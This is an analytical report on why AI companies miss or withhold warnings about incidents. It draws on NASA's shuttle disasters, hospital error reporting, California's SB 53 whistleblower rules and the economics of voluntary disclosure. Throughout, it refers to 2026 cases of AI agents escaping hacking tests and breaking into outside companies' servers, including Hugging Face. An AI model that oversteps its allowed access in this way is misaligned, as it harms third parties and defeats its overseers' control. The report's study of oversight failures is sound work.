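These channels are also slow, because companies designed them mainly for reports of misconduct. Seven days is a reasonable time to acknowledge a complaint about a manager, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face four days after their hacking tests resumed. An employee who sees a model on the open internet needs a duty officer's phone number, with the whistleblowing line as a fallback if the officer doesn't act.

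### Meta and its former policy director

An exit agreement can matter more than a decent policy, as Meta's treatment of a former executive shows. Sarah Wynn-Williams, once a director of global public policy at Facebook, wrote a memoir called *Careless People*. Meta went to arbitration, saying the memoir broke a non-disparagement agreement she had signed when she left. An emergency ruling barred her from promoting the book or disparaging the company, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach, according to the Future of Life Institute. Her lawyer says he can't promote it either.

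Meta can fairly say that Wynn-Williams signed the agreement and that it is entitled to enforce a contract. The dispute isn't about an AI incident, but an AI researcher leaving Meta has to guess whether the company would treat criticism of its safety practices differently, and she would risk $50,000 each time if she guessed wrong. The institute found no statement from Meta that such agreements cannot prevent reports about safety. Publishing one would be easy and need not affect the company's case against Wynn-Williams.

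### Whom California protects

Under California's SB 53, a frontier developer may not use a rule or contract to stop a "covered employee" from reporting certain dangers, and may not retaliate against one who does. A covered employee is someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the act. The law protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above the employee, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or correct the problem, but it doesn't mention journalists.

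Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports and responses with their officers and directors at least once a quarter, excluding any whom the report accuses. It is difficult to update an anonymous person without a system for replying to them, and the Future of Life Institute found such a system only at Anthropic.

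The act helps an employee who goes to court. She has to show that her report probably contributed to her punishment. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have punished her anyway for legitimate reasons. She can ask for an order against the company while the case continues, and recover her legal fees if she wins.

The main criticism of these protections is that they cover too few people. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, argues that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened the safeguards that critics had sought. The definition supports the first claim, since it covers a safety analyst but probably not an engineer who trains models and notices something odd. It also does not mention contractors, such as the staff of an outside testing firm.

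Supporters of SB 53 can point to a clause that preserves California's general whistleblower statute and expressly mentions employees not covered by SB 53's own whistleblower provisions. Any employee can therefore report a violation of SB 53. The law also requires a large developer to comply with its own published framework, so an ordinary engineer who sees the company break a promise in that document can report it as a violation.

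The general statute protects people who report illegal conduct, but not those who report dangers that break no law. Neither that statute nor SB 53 protects an engineer outside the risk team who believes a lawful experiment is dangerous. SB 53 would protect a covered colleague who took the same information to the attorney general, provided the danger was great enough.

Even when covered employees report a danger, it has to meet SB 53's high threshold for a catastrophic risk. The OpenAI team that saw agents on the internet in May 2026 would have struggled to argue that a single odd connection posed a danger on that scale. The employees who discussed Van Rootselaar's account would have had even less protection. An attack by one gunman was unlikely to meet the threshold, reports to the Canadian police aren't protected, and it isn't clear that OpenAI's decision broke any law they could have reported.

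New York City's council is considering giving whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay for breaking the law, according to KSAT. A tenth of California's maximum penalty, for example, would be $100,000, which may not tempt a researcher who would be giving up equity and perhaps a career. From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish a yearly anonymised summary of the reports from covered employees that his office has reviewed, which should provide some evidence of whether employees are using the law.

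## What research on other organisations says about ignored warnings

Few AI employees can say publicly what happened to a warning inside their company. Other organisations have left much fuller records, mostly because people died and governments then demanded the documents. Researchers have studied the losses of the American space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003 especially closely. In both cases engineers had raised the problem that destroyed the shuttle.

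### How NASA came to accept a dangerous seal

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) recounts the Challenger disaster. On the night of January 27, 1986, engineers from the contractor Morton Thiokol argued in an emergency teleconference that NASA should not launch the shuttle the next morning. The forecast was below freezing, and they feared that the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster rockets, would fail in the cold. NASA overruled them. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven astronauts.

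In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that the Challenger launch was a disastrous mistake rather than misconduct, although many people had assumed that managers knowingly risked lives to keep to a schedule. She used NASA's original documents and interviews to reconstruct how the decisions had looked to the people making them. In a later paper, *Theorizing disaster*, she explains that her own errors during the research led her to errors in the documentary record.

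Vaughan found a cycle that NASA repeated for years:

1. Engineers saw a sign of danger, such as erosion of an O-ring.
2. NASA officially acknowledged the problem.
3. Engineers reviewed the evidence.
4. NASA officially accepted the risk.
5. The shuttle flew.

When the shuttle came back safely, NASA used the damage it had just accepted as the standard for judging the next flight. Engineers compared each new result with the previous one, so a cautious standard in 1977 had become a very risky one by 1986 without anyone deciding to make such a large change. This process is called the normalisation of deviance, and the repairs made it worse because they seemed to work. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers added heat-resistant putty as an extra sealant, and the shuttle's continued returns made their fixes look successful.

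By the night before the launch, the engineers had to prove that flying was dangerous, and they had too little data on low temperatures to do so. NASA had followed its procedures, so another layer of review might not have stopped the launch.

Vaughan also found that knowledge was scattered among groups that didn't share it, according to PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary on a US health agency's patient safety site. An engineer could therefore know more about a danger than the people approving the flight did.

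Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found normalisation of deviance in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail, so the process is evidently not unique to NASA. But researchers who look for it in high-risk industries are likely to find examples, and these studies don't establish how often organisations lower their standards without ever having an accident.

### Three requests for a photograph

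In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. Staff reviewing the launch film noticed it the next day. They wanted the US military to photograph the wing in orbit, but it never did. The damaged shuttle broke up on re-entry 16 days after launch, killing all seven people on board.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, or CAIB, counted three separate requests for pictures and eight other missed opportunities to discover the damage.

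| Day of mission | Who asked | Whom they asked | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Head of the group reviewing the launch film | A senior launch manager, in person | He phoned a military contact on day 7 |
| 6 | A manager at the contractor United Space Alliance | The head of shuttle systems integration, by phone | He asked a Defense Department office what a request would involve |
| 6 | Co-chair of the engineers analysing the strike | The head of a shuttle engineering office, by email | He heard the next day that shuttle managers were not seeking pictures |

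On day 7 the military began looking for a way to take the pictures. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, asked several managers whether anyone had a "requirement" for them, and they said no. She did not ask the engineers analysing the strike, and NASA cancelled the request within 90 minutes of making it.

The engineers thought NASA had rejected their request, although the cancellation was partly a response to the first request, which was not theirs. They also learned that managers would seek pictures only for a "mandatory" need. They couldn't show that the need was mandatory without the pictures, because they needed them to find out how bad the damage was.

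The engineers' request had gone through their own department because none of the mission managers was clearly in charge of their work. Managers therefore treated it as something the engineers would like to have, not something the mission needed. Nobody in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance to know how good military pictures could be, or tried to find out.

A computer model predicted that the foam would have gone deeper than the thickness of the heat-resistant tiles. The engineers discounted the result because the model had overestimated damage in tests with small debris, but this piece of foam was about 400 times larger than anything in those tests.

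Some of them later told investigators they had feared ridicule from colleagues and managers if they pressed the point. Safety staff attended the meetings but did not challenge anything, and NASA's most senior safety official deferred to the shuttle managers.

Foam had also hit shuttles before without causing a disaster. After a strike in October 2002, NASA classified this type of foam loss as less serious than it ever had before. Ham privately called the case for continuing to fly after that strike "lousy", but CAIB thought she was already more concerned about delays to the next mission. NASA had staked its credibility on finishing the core of the space station by February 19, 2004, and had sent managers a screensaver counting down to that date.

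A photograph of the damage might have saved the crew. NASA later judged that it could have sent another shuttle, Atlantis, to collect them if it had known about the damage before day 7. The rescue would have been difficult and needed a flawless launch, so it might have failed.

CAIB's account supports Vaughan's theory, but it isn't fully independent of her. *NASA Revisited* describes how she joined the board's staff and wrote a chapter of its report. The emails and logs the board published are stronger support, because readers can check who asked for the pictures and who replied.

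### Why the best hospital units reported more errors

In the 1990s Amy Edmondson studied drug errors in eight hospital units. She expected units with better leadership and working relationships to make fewer errors, but detected error rates were higher where staff gave their nurse manager and unit better ratings. CIO Insight's *Organizational Behavior* reports that the best units appeared to make more than ten times as many errors as the worst.

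Edmondson then sent in a second researcher, who interviewed and observed staff without knowing her results or hypothesis. In the two units with the most recorded errors, nurses said it was normal to document mistakes and that they were never afraid to tell the manager. Managers in other units were more punitive about errors, and one nurse there said she "was made to feel like a two-year-old", according to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*.

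Edmondson concluded that the number of recorded errors depended on both how many errors people made and how willing they were to report them (Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarises her 1996 paper). Suppose one unit makes 100 errors and reports 10% of them, while another makes 50 and reports 60%. The second unit is safer, but it records 30 errors while the first records only 10.

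Edmondson studied only eight units and reached her explanation after seeing the surprising result, but the second researcher's observations make it considerably more convincing. A long list of reported errors isn't necessarily a good sign, but her finding means that nobody can rank two organisations by their number of reports without also measuring how many errors each one misses.

Edmondson also found large differences between units in the same hospital, which she attributed to particular doctors and nurse managers. An AI company could therefore have a generally open culture even though the team running its most dangerous tests is afraid to speak up.

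A larger study, by Vogus and Sutcliffe, surveyed more than 1,000 nurses in 78 units. It found that safety-minded working habits helped more in units that also made extensive use of care pathways, which are standard plans for treating a condition. PSNet's *The impact of safety organizing, trusted leadership, and care pathways* (2011) cites this as a reason not to rely on procedures or culture alone. But the study measured success by reported medication errors, so Edmondson's problem applies here too, and PSNet warns that such data have limitations.

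### Why people keep quiet

Besides fearing ridicule, as the Columbia engineers did, or blame, as the nurses did, staff may have to admit breaking a rule in order to report an error. Hospitals want nurses both to follow safety protocols and to be open about mistakes. Infection Control Today describes a study of this conflict in 54 Belgian nursing teams and reports that patient safety improves when leaders' actions match what they say about safety. An AI researcher who gave an agent more network access than the rules allowed would face the same conflict if the agent misused it.

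Software teams are a closer comparison to AI developers. *Psychological Safety in Software Engineering Teams* (2026), a review of published research, links open and respectful cultures with participation, and treats blame as a barrier to feeling safe to speak. It finds that the wider organisation matters as well as the team, so a good manager may not be enough if executives dismiss concerns.

These studies mostly establish associations, and open teams may attract confident people who would have spoken up anyway. Larger samples don't remove this problem. *Moderating Effects of Learning Climate on the Impact of RN Staffing* (Chang and Mark, 2011) used data from 279 nursing units in 146 randomly chosen hospitals, but a survey at one point in time can't establish whether a good climate came before good reporting. Experiments that changed how managers respond to bad news would better test whether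 an AI company could get more warnings by doing the same.

### Whether a good culture can prevent accidents

Some organisations do dangerous work for years with few serious accidents. *Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach* (2026) attributes the safety of these "high-reliability organisations" to certain principles and practices. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe identified five principles: preoccupation with failure, reluctance to simplify, sensitivity to operations, commitment to resilience, and deference to expertise.

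Preoccupation with failure means investigating small faults because they may be signs of a larger one. Deference to expertise means letting the people who know most about a problem decide what to do, whatever their rank. At NASA, the engineers studying the foam strike could then have ordered the photographs themselves.

Organisations can easily claim to follow these principles. For example, *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), a paper on making AI systems more reliable, describes combining several "expert" opinions from AI models as deference to expertise. This may improve the answers, but it has nothing to do with whether a manager listens to a junior engineer. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) applies the theory more faithfully by recommending that AI researchers look hard for failures and invite public audits and outside criticism.

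The sociologist Charles Perrow was much more pessimistic, arguing in 1984 that catastrophic failure is inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways nobody expects, and in a tightly coupled one, a fault spreads before anyone can intervene. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a relief valve stuck open and operators saw contradictory readings, a combination their training had not covered. If Perrow is right, a good culture can't make such a system safe, because even willing and well-trained people won't understand the problem in time.

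There is some evidence for each view. Vaughan (2024) also studied air traffic control, which she treats as a system that mostly gets things right. By contrast, Barkett and colleagues cite Scott Sagan, who studied nuclear weapons and found that political pressure and bureaucratic interests add to the dangers Perrow described.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that people knew about the risks before disasters such as Challenger, Three Mile Island and Chernobyl but did not act on them. They also accept that accidents can happen when every component works as intended. They would rather remove a hazard from the design than rely on people to control it.

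The dispute is hard to settle because both sides tend to choose cases by their outcome. Researchers who study high reliability pick organisations with good records, while accident researchers pick organisations that have had a disaster. An organisation with a good record may just have been lucky so far.

Perrow's theory doesn't explain very well why NASA and OpenAI failed to act on warnings. Both had time to act, and a better culture could have made a difference. NASA had about two weeks between the foam strike and re-entry, and OpenAI had 46 days between the first sighting of agents on the internet and the breach of Hugging Face. The theory better explains the breach itself, in which agents used a shared software server in ways its operators had not intended.

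Better design can also give people more time to notice problems. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) points out that aviation safely uses AI weather predictions, even though they are sometimes wrong, because the rest of the system allows for errors. A developer could similarly run hacking tests on computers with no physical connection to the internet, so that the model couldn't reach another company's servers even if staff took a day to notice a problem.

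### Signs that a plan will work under pressure

This research suggests five things an outsider could look for in a developer's incident-response plan.

A junior employee should be able to stop a run first and justify it afterwards. Engineers on the space shuttle Columbia had to prove a danger before managers would help them investigate it. OpenAI's 30-minute rule puts the burden of proof in the right place, but only for the most severe alerts. A company could also publish how often staff have stopped runs, including for false alarms, since people may not use this power if colleagues have got into trouble for using it.

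People who notice something odd need a fixed way to report it to someone who must reply with reasons. At NASA, three requests for photographs went through three different routes, and the engineers never properly understood why they were refused. The Anthropic policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* committed the company to tracking and investigating reports of noncompliance, but a model can behave strangely without anyone breaking the policy. OpenAI's September process covers such behaviour but isn't designed for emergencies. CAIB suggested making photographs a standard requirement for every flight, so that nobody would have to request them. Routine checks for outside connections during AI tests would also remove the need for a request.

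Barkett and colleagues recommend that anyone who lets work continue after a warning write down why, and judge the risk against the original limit rather than what the company tolerated last time. They also want safety objections to get written replies, and a way to raise them outside the management chain that is under pressure to release a product. OpenAI's account of its July restart gives no reason for letting work continue.

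Drills should simulate confusing situations and include senior managers. After the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended that mission managers train with contractors and other parts of NASA for emergencies that involve many unknowns. Z.ai says it has held a live drill, and NVIDIA has promised regular ones. An AI developer's drills should also include its outside testing firms, such as Irregular.

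The last sign is a large number of reports about small problems. The Future of Life Institute gave the large developers no credit for publishing such figures. By Edmondson's reasoning, the more than 80 incidents alleged in California's lawsuit don't prove that OpenAI is less safe than a company that reported none.

A company can put all five on paper without changing how its staff behave. Kroll and colleagues warn about "risk-reduction rituals" that nobody has shown to make systems safer. The date of the last drill and a list of the faults it exposed would be better evidence of changed behaviour than a promise to hold drills.

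### How well the comparison fits AI companies

Barkett and colleagues argue that AI laboratories face four pressures that have preceded disasters elsewhere: deadlines, overconfidence from past success, a division of work that keeps information from decision-makers, and outside oversight that loses its independence. Their example of weak oversight is the Boeing 737 MAX, which had two crashes, in 2018 and 2019. Boeing employees had done much of the safety certification on behalf of the US aviation regulator, whose managers overruled concerns from its own engineers. AI companies likewise write and apply most of their own safety rules.

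The argument is plausible, but there is little evidence from inside AI companies. Barkett and colleagues claim that people who urge caution in AI development now carry the burden of proof, as they did at NASA. They cite four works for this, which are largely about the theory of AI races, and two of them date from 2016 or earlier. They admit that they have no "smoking gun" and that resignations and changes to safety policies could also come from companies learning as they go.

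They suggest looking at what prompts a company to change its policies. New safety information would point to learning, while competition would point to slipping standards. The record so far is mixed. OpenAI adopted its 30-minute rule after its own failure, which looks like learning, but Anthropic's decision to drop its unilateral commitments to stop looks more like a response to competitors.

The Hugging Face breach also fits only part of Vaughan's theory. NASA repeatedly reviewed and formally accepted a known danger. At OpenAI, different groups seem to have noticed different signs over about six weeks, which better fits her finding about scattered knowledge. Only the June advice to let a test continue closely resembles NASA's acceptance of risk. A shared record of warnings would help with scattered knowledge, but slipping standards call for a limit that the team running the test can't change.

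AI development moves much faster than spaceflight. NASA's standard for the seals slipped over about nine years, and investigators later criticised a launch rate of nine flights in 12 months. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs in its first review alone. With so many runs, staff could get used to strange behaviour within weeks. But AI companies also have far more near misses to learn from, and stopping one test costs much less than postponing a shuttle launch, so they have less excuse for continuing after a warning.

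Commercial competition adds to the pressure on managers, but NASA's managers felt pressed by a political deadline even though they had no commercial rival. Slowing the AI race would help, but a company could still create the same pressure with its own release dates.

Barkett and colleagues describe the leading AI laboratories as "adolescent institutions" with little experience. That description fits OpenAI and Anthropic better than Google, which has run large computer systems for decades. Google still took at least seven weeks to learn that Gemini had broken into three companies.

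Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that staff at AI companies know more about the risks of their technology, and about how organisations fail, than people at NASA or Boeing did at a similar stage. But knowing about an earlier disaster may not be enough to prevent another. CAIB expected to find a vigorous safety organisation at NASA because of the Challenger inquiry. Instead, it found overconfident shuttle managers and engineers who relied on cumbersome regulations at the expense of basic safety.

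## When private firms disclose bad news

Even when a warning reaches a company's leaders, they may decide not to tell the public, as Google's managers did after Gemini's break-ins. Economists have studied such decisions since the early 1980s, mostly by asking when managers will tell investors news that lowers the firm's value.

### Why silence should fail

In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently showed that, under certain conditions, firms will reveal even bad news when no law requires it. Lecture notes from Duke University (2025) list the conditions: the manager always has the information, the market knows this, and disclosure costs nothing. The disclosure must also be verifiable, so that a firm can keep quiet but can't lie.

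Suppose every AI developer knows how good its own safety record is, on a scale from 0 (worst) to 100 (best), with all values equally likely. If nobody publishes anything, customers assume the average, 50. Every developer above 50 is then underrated, so it publishes its record. Customers now assume that the silent developers, who lie between 0 and 50, average 25. Those above 25 then publish, the assumption falls to 12.5, and so on until only the very worst have nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this unravelling. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) describes the same process one firm at a time, starting with the firm that has the best news.

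Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, gives a short proof that no group of firms will all stay silent. Investors value a silent firm at the average value of all the silent firms. The best of them is worth more than that average, so it would rather disclose.

Customers can apply the same reasoning to what a salesman leaves out. In *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, Milgrom (2008) imagines a salesman who shows a chart of a particular furnace's low lifetime cost. A sceptical buyer would ask which figures are missing from the chart.

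AI developers did not behave like this in 2026. When Google said nothing in August, few people concluded that Gemini had done something terrible, because they couldn't tell whether Google had anything to report.

### A threshold for keeping quiet

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offers an explanation for why managers withhold news that would move the share price but reveal nothing useful to a competitor. In its model, outsiders don't know whether a manager has any news. A manager who has none can't prove it, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one with no news.

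Take the same scale from 0 to 100, and let q be the probability that a developer knows its own record. Informed developers publish if their record is above some threshold T and otherwise stay silent. Outsiders who hear nothing could be dealing with either of two groups:

- uninformed developers, who make up a share 1 − q of all developers and have an average record of 50
- informed developers below the threshold, who make up a share qT/100 and have an average record of T/2.

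Outsiders value silence at the weighted average of the two groups. A developer exactly at the threshold must do equally well by publishing, which gives it T, and by staying silent. So:

T = [50(1 − q) + (qT/100)(T/2)] / [(1 − q) + qT/100]

Multiplying out and collecting terms gives:

(1 − q)(50 − T) = qT²/200

If q is 0.5, the equation becomes T² + 200T − 10,000 = 0, and T is about 41.4. If q is 0.9, it becomes 9T² + 200T − 10,000 = 0, and T is about 24.0. The table also includes a case in which almost every developer is informed.

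| Chance that a developer knows its record | Threshold | Share of all developers hiding a bad record | Share of silent developers hiding a bad record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41.4 | 21% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 24.0 | 22% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 9.1 | 9% | 90% |

Better monitoring therefore leads developers to disclose worse news, but concealment becomes rare only when monitoring is almost complete. When q rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the share of developers hiding something hardly changes, because many that previously didn't know about their bad records now know and hide them. Outsiders still learn more from silence, because at q = 0.9 a silent developer is more likely than not to be concealing a bad record.

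Better monitoring lowers the disclosure threshold only if outsiders know about it. A developer that secretly improves its monitoring discovers more bad news but has no new reason to share it. Once Anthropic announced its searches of old transcripts, it could no longer plead ignorance about them. Other developers could do the same by publishing which records they have searched, how, and when.

Outside evaluators can help even if they must keep the details confidential. In Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, the disclosure threshold falls as investors become more likely to know whether a firm has received information. An evaluator inside a company could therefore encourage disclosure by confirming that a search had finished and had found something, without saying what it was. METR's agreement with Anthropic would be more useful to the public if it allowed such a statement.

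### When disclosure is expensive

Firms may also stay silent because disclosure is costly, even when everyone knows they have the information. Robert Verrecchia added a fixed cost of disclosure to the theory in 1983. On the same scale, a developer at the threshold T gets T minus the cost if it publishes and T/2, the average of the silent developers, if it doesn't. These amounts are equal at the threshold, so T is twice the cost. If the cost is 10, every developer below 20 stays silent, and if it is 50 or more, they all do.

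Smith notes the common criticism that the cost of disclosure should depend on the news. For incidents it clearly does, since a company that admits a serious break-in can expect more lawsuits than one that admits a failed attempt. This makes companies even less likely to disclose their worst incidents voluntarily.

Outsiders know that OpenAI can find out who let the June test continue, so the cost of lawsuits explains its silence on that point better than Dye's model does.

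### A duty to report can discourage looking

A legal duty to disclose can discourage firms from testing their products. *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) studies sellers who can test their products before selling them, and concludes that "only if disclosure is mandatory will a seller not test and disclose".

The argument depends on buyers being unable to see whether a seller has run a test. If disclosure is voluntary, a silent seller can't convince buyers that it never tested. They suspect it of hiding a bad result, so it may as well test and publish. If the law makes sellers publish whatever they find, and buyers trust them to obey, buyers conclude that a silent seller hasn't tested and value its product at the average, 50 on the earlier scale. Testing would also bring the seller 50 on average, so even a small testing cost would deter it.

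Reporting laws for AI create a similar incentive, because a developer that never searches its logs has no incident to report. The incentive is strongest when the search is optional, nobody else is likely to find the incident, and the developer can keep operating without knowing about it. Old break-ins that no victim has noticed fit this description well. Anthropic's January incident might never have been discovered if the company had not read those transcripts.

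The idea that ignorance protects a firm applies much less well to live monitoring. A developer needs to know whether its model is attacking someone today, if only to protect its own systems, and the victim may notice the attack anyway. OpenAI could not count on ignorance to protect it when its agents left thousands of posts on a public wiki.

The theory's other prediction, that sellers will test when disclosure is voluntary, fit events in 2026 poorly. American law required companies to report almost none of these incidents, yet they read few of their transcripts until July. They could easily stay silent because outsiders didn't treat silence as an admission. A broad duty to report would have discouraged few searches before July, but it could discourage companies from continuing the expensive ones they have since begun.

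Requiring developers to search for break-ins as well as report them would avoid the problem, but it might not leave people better off. In a model of product quality from a working paper by the FTC, the US agency for consumer protection and competition, firms often test more than is good for society, and compulsory testing can make people better or worse off. But that model concerns information for buyers. The harm from a break-in falls on people who aren't the developer's customers, so without a requirement the developer will probably search too little.

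Making every search visible also has a drawback. Herresthal, an economist at the University of Bonn, compared hidden and observable testing when a decision-maker, such as a regulator, has a higher safety standard than the tester. If their standards differ enough, hidden testing can leave both better off, possibly because a tester who expects one bad result to get the product rejected runs fewer tests when others can see them. A regulator could reduce that fear by not penalizing developers for every incident they find.

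### Companies that hid cyber-attacks

Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne tested Dye's theory on 276 cyber-attacks against listed American companies between 2010 and 2015. They classed 143 attacks as disclosed because the company announced them no later than outsiders discovered them. They classed 47 as withheld because the company had known about the attack for at least two days before an outsider revealed it. Companies treated the remaining 86 as immaterial.

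*Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) reports that share prices fell by an average of 0.72% in the month after a company disclosed an attack, and by 3.56% in the month after outsiders revealed one the company had withheld. It concludes that companies hide the more severe attacks.

They also used Dye's model to estimate how suspicious investors must be before managers disclose an attack. If the damage from disclosed attacks is spread evenly between zero and the most that a company will disclose, that maximum is twice the average, or 1.44%. Dividing this by 3.56% suggests that managers disclose an attack once investors think there is at least about a 40% chance that one has happened.

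The share prices alone don't establish that the withheld attacks were worse, because investors may also have punished companies for withholding them. A separate severity index, from 0 to 10, avoids this problem. Withheld attacks averaged 4.9 and disclosed attacks 4.3, a small difference that could plausibly be due to chance. The companies' own damage estimates differ by much more, but only 32 of the disclosed and withheld attacks had an estimate. None of these comparisons can include attacks that never became public, which may be the most important ones.

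Differences between state laws provide better evidence of cause, since a company doesn't choose where to incorporate because of a later attack. Companies incorporated in states with stricter notification rules withheld 11.8% of attacks, compared with 19% elsewhere. This suggests that a legal duty helps, although the 11.8% represents only about six attacks. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found that managers were less likely to trade on news of an undisclosed attack when state law clearly required them to report it than when the duty depended on their own judgement. California's test of "materially increased catastrophic risk" leaves much to AI developers' judgement.

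### Whether disclosure laws protect anyone

All American states now require companies to tell people when a breach exposes their personal data. States adopted these laws at different times, so researchers can compare states that already had a law with states that didn't. *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) made this comparison using reports to the FTC. The laws reduced identity theft by an average of 6.1% between 2002 and 2009, according to the Kansas City Fed's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2016).

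*Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2022) used FTC reports since 2000 to compare the effects of different requirements in breach notification laws. A basic duty to tell consumers and a right for individuals to sue each had little effect. A duty to notify state regulators reduced reports of identity theft by about 10%, while laws that also covered low-risk breaches increased them by 4%.

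These comparisons are better than a simple before-and-after count, but a state that makes companies notify a regulator may also enforce its other laws more vigorously. Reports of identity theft are also an imperfect measure. People who receive a warning letter are more likely to check their accounts and report a problem, so some of the 4% increase could come from better detection.

Kesari's results support sending AI incident reports to an authority that can act on them. They also partly support the Frontier Model Forum's worry about trivial reports, though an agency can sort them better than consumers who no longer open breach notices.

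Legislators also hoped that companies would improve their security for fear that customers would leave a careless one. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) examines whether customers left the American retailer Home Depot after thieves stole 56 million card numbers from it in 2014. Using 20 weeks of debit card sales at 302 stores, it compares the 188 stores that had a branch of the main competitor, Lowe's, within three miles to the 114 that didn't, since angry customers near a Lowe's could easily switch.

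They found no loss of sales at the stores with a competitor nearby. The estimate was close to zero, but its margin of error includes a fall of roughly 16%. The estimate for the number of visits is more precise, with a margin of error that includes a fall of about 5%. The design would also not detect a boycott that affected all the stores equally. A small loss is therefore still possible, but a large loss of customers is unlikely.

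Hydari and colleagues conclude that disclosure laws may do little to make firms more careful. The same result also weakens a company's excuse for not disclosing bad news, because managers who fear losing customers may be overestimating the loss.

### Hospitals that admitted their errors

Doctors have long worried that admitting an error invites a lawsuit. In 2001, the University of Michigan Health System began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation. *Liability claims and costs before and after implementation of a medical error disclosure program* (2010) compares claims from before and after this change, covering 1995 to 2007.

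| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per 100,000 patient encounters, monthly average | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per 100,000 patient encounters, monthly average | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |

Total liability costs fell by about 59%. But the study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were falling throughout Michigan during the study's later years. The researchers say their design cannot establish cause. The health system also had its own insurer and often accepted legal responsibility for its doctors, so it could make an offer without arguing at length over who would pay.

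Kachalia, Sands and colleagues (2018), in *Effects Of A Communication-And-Resolution Program On Hospitals’ Malpractice Claims And Costs*, added the missing comparison by following four Massachusetts hospitals that adopted a similar programme and others that did not. New claims fell at three of the four and stayed flat at the comparison hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Study: Communication-and-resolution programs can cut liability claims*. None of the four had a worse liability trend after it began disclosing errors.

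These studies give good reason to doubt that candour ruins hospitals financially. The evidence that it saves them money is weaker, because the benefits varied between hospitals, and hospitals that volunteer for such a programme may be better run in other ways.

AI developers can't assume they would do as well as hospitals. An injured patient usually knows that something went wrong, so an honest explanation may prevent a lawsuit that was already likely. The two organisations Anthropic first reached in July hadn't noticed the intrusions, so by calling them, Anthropic revealed a claim they didn't know they had. Hospitals also offered money. To copy them, a developer would have to pay for the victim's investigation and repairs.

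### The pressures on an AI developer

A developer that plans to sell shares to the public has a reason to delay bad news, because its managers want a high price on the day of the sale. But American securities law makes a company liable for leaving important facts out of its prospectus, so an offering can also lead it to disclose old incidents. The pressure to keep quiet is probably greatest in the months before the company files its prospectus.

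A developer that worries about losing customers' trust mostly has reason to stay silent about an incident. Home Depot's experience suggests that customers forgive easily, but businesses that give AI agents access to their own systems may not. Poor security at a retailer doesn't make its goods worse, whereas an agent that misbehaves is itself the product. These businesses would also have the most reason to leave if they learned that the developer had hidden an incident.

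The risk of lawsuits can discourage disclosure or encourage it. Amir and colleagues think fear of lawsuits is probably the real reason for much corporate silence, but they also found that companies in industries with a high risk of litigation were more likely to disclose. Both can be true if a company expects a lawsuit when it discloses an attack and a worse one if it is caught hiding the attack. Its choice then depends on the chance of being caught. If disclosure would cost $20 million and discovered concealment $60 million, silence is cheaper on average when that chance is below one in three.

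Legal privilege, which protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers, affects what a company discloses more than whether it discloses. If lawyers commission an investigation, the company may be able to keep the findings out of court, but may lose that protection by publishing them. This encourages the company to announce the incident without saying who made which decision.

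How rivals affect disclosure depends on whether they have the same problem. Smith distinguishes news about a single firm from news about a whole market. A fault found at only one developer gives customers a reason to go elsewhere, so its managers will want to hide it. If all developers share the fault, admitting it first is much less damaging once the others follow. OpenAI made this argument in its defence when California sued it.

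Developers that want to shape regulation have a reason to disclose selectively. They gain from publicising incidents that new rules would address if they want those rules, and from saying nothing if they oppose them. OpenAI may be an example, as its proposed amendment to SB 53 best fits the Hugging Face breach.

Managers sometimes disclose bad news when none of these pressures seems to require it. Smith suggests they may be building a reputation for being forthcoming. A developer that has published embarrassing incidents will be more believable when it later says that a search found nothing. Anthropic's report that its wider search found no further serious incidents is more believable because the company had already published four.

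Keeping a reputation for openness is a good reason for a company to be candid if it expects to need the public's trust for many years and outsiders can sometimes catch a lie. The reason is weaker for a company close to a share sale. Such a reputation is least reliable when an incident is so damaging that the company might not survive disclosing it.

### Deadlines, penalties and protected reports

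Most reporting deadlines start only when a company discovers an incident, which gives companies an incentive to leave logs unread. American rules on health data address this by treating a breach as discovered on the day the organisation would have known about it with reasonable diligence. An AI law could use the same wording, which would remove much of that incentive but lead to arguments about what a reasonable search would have found.

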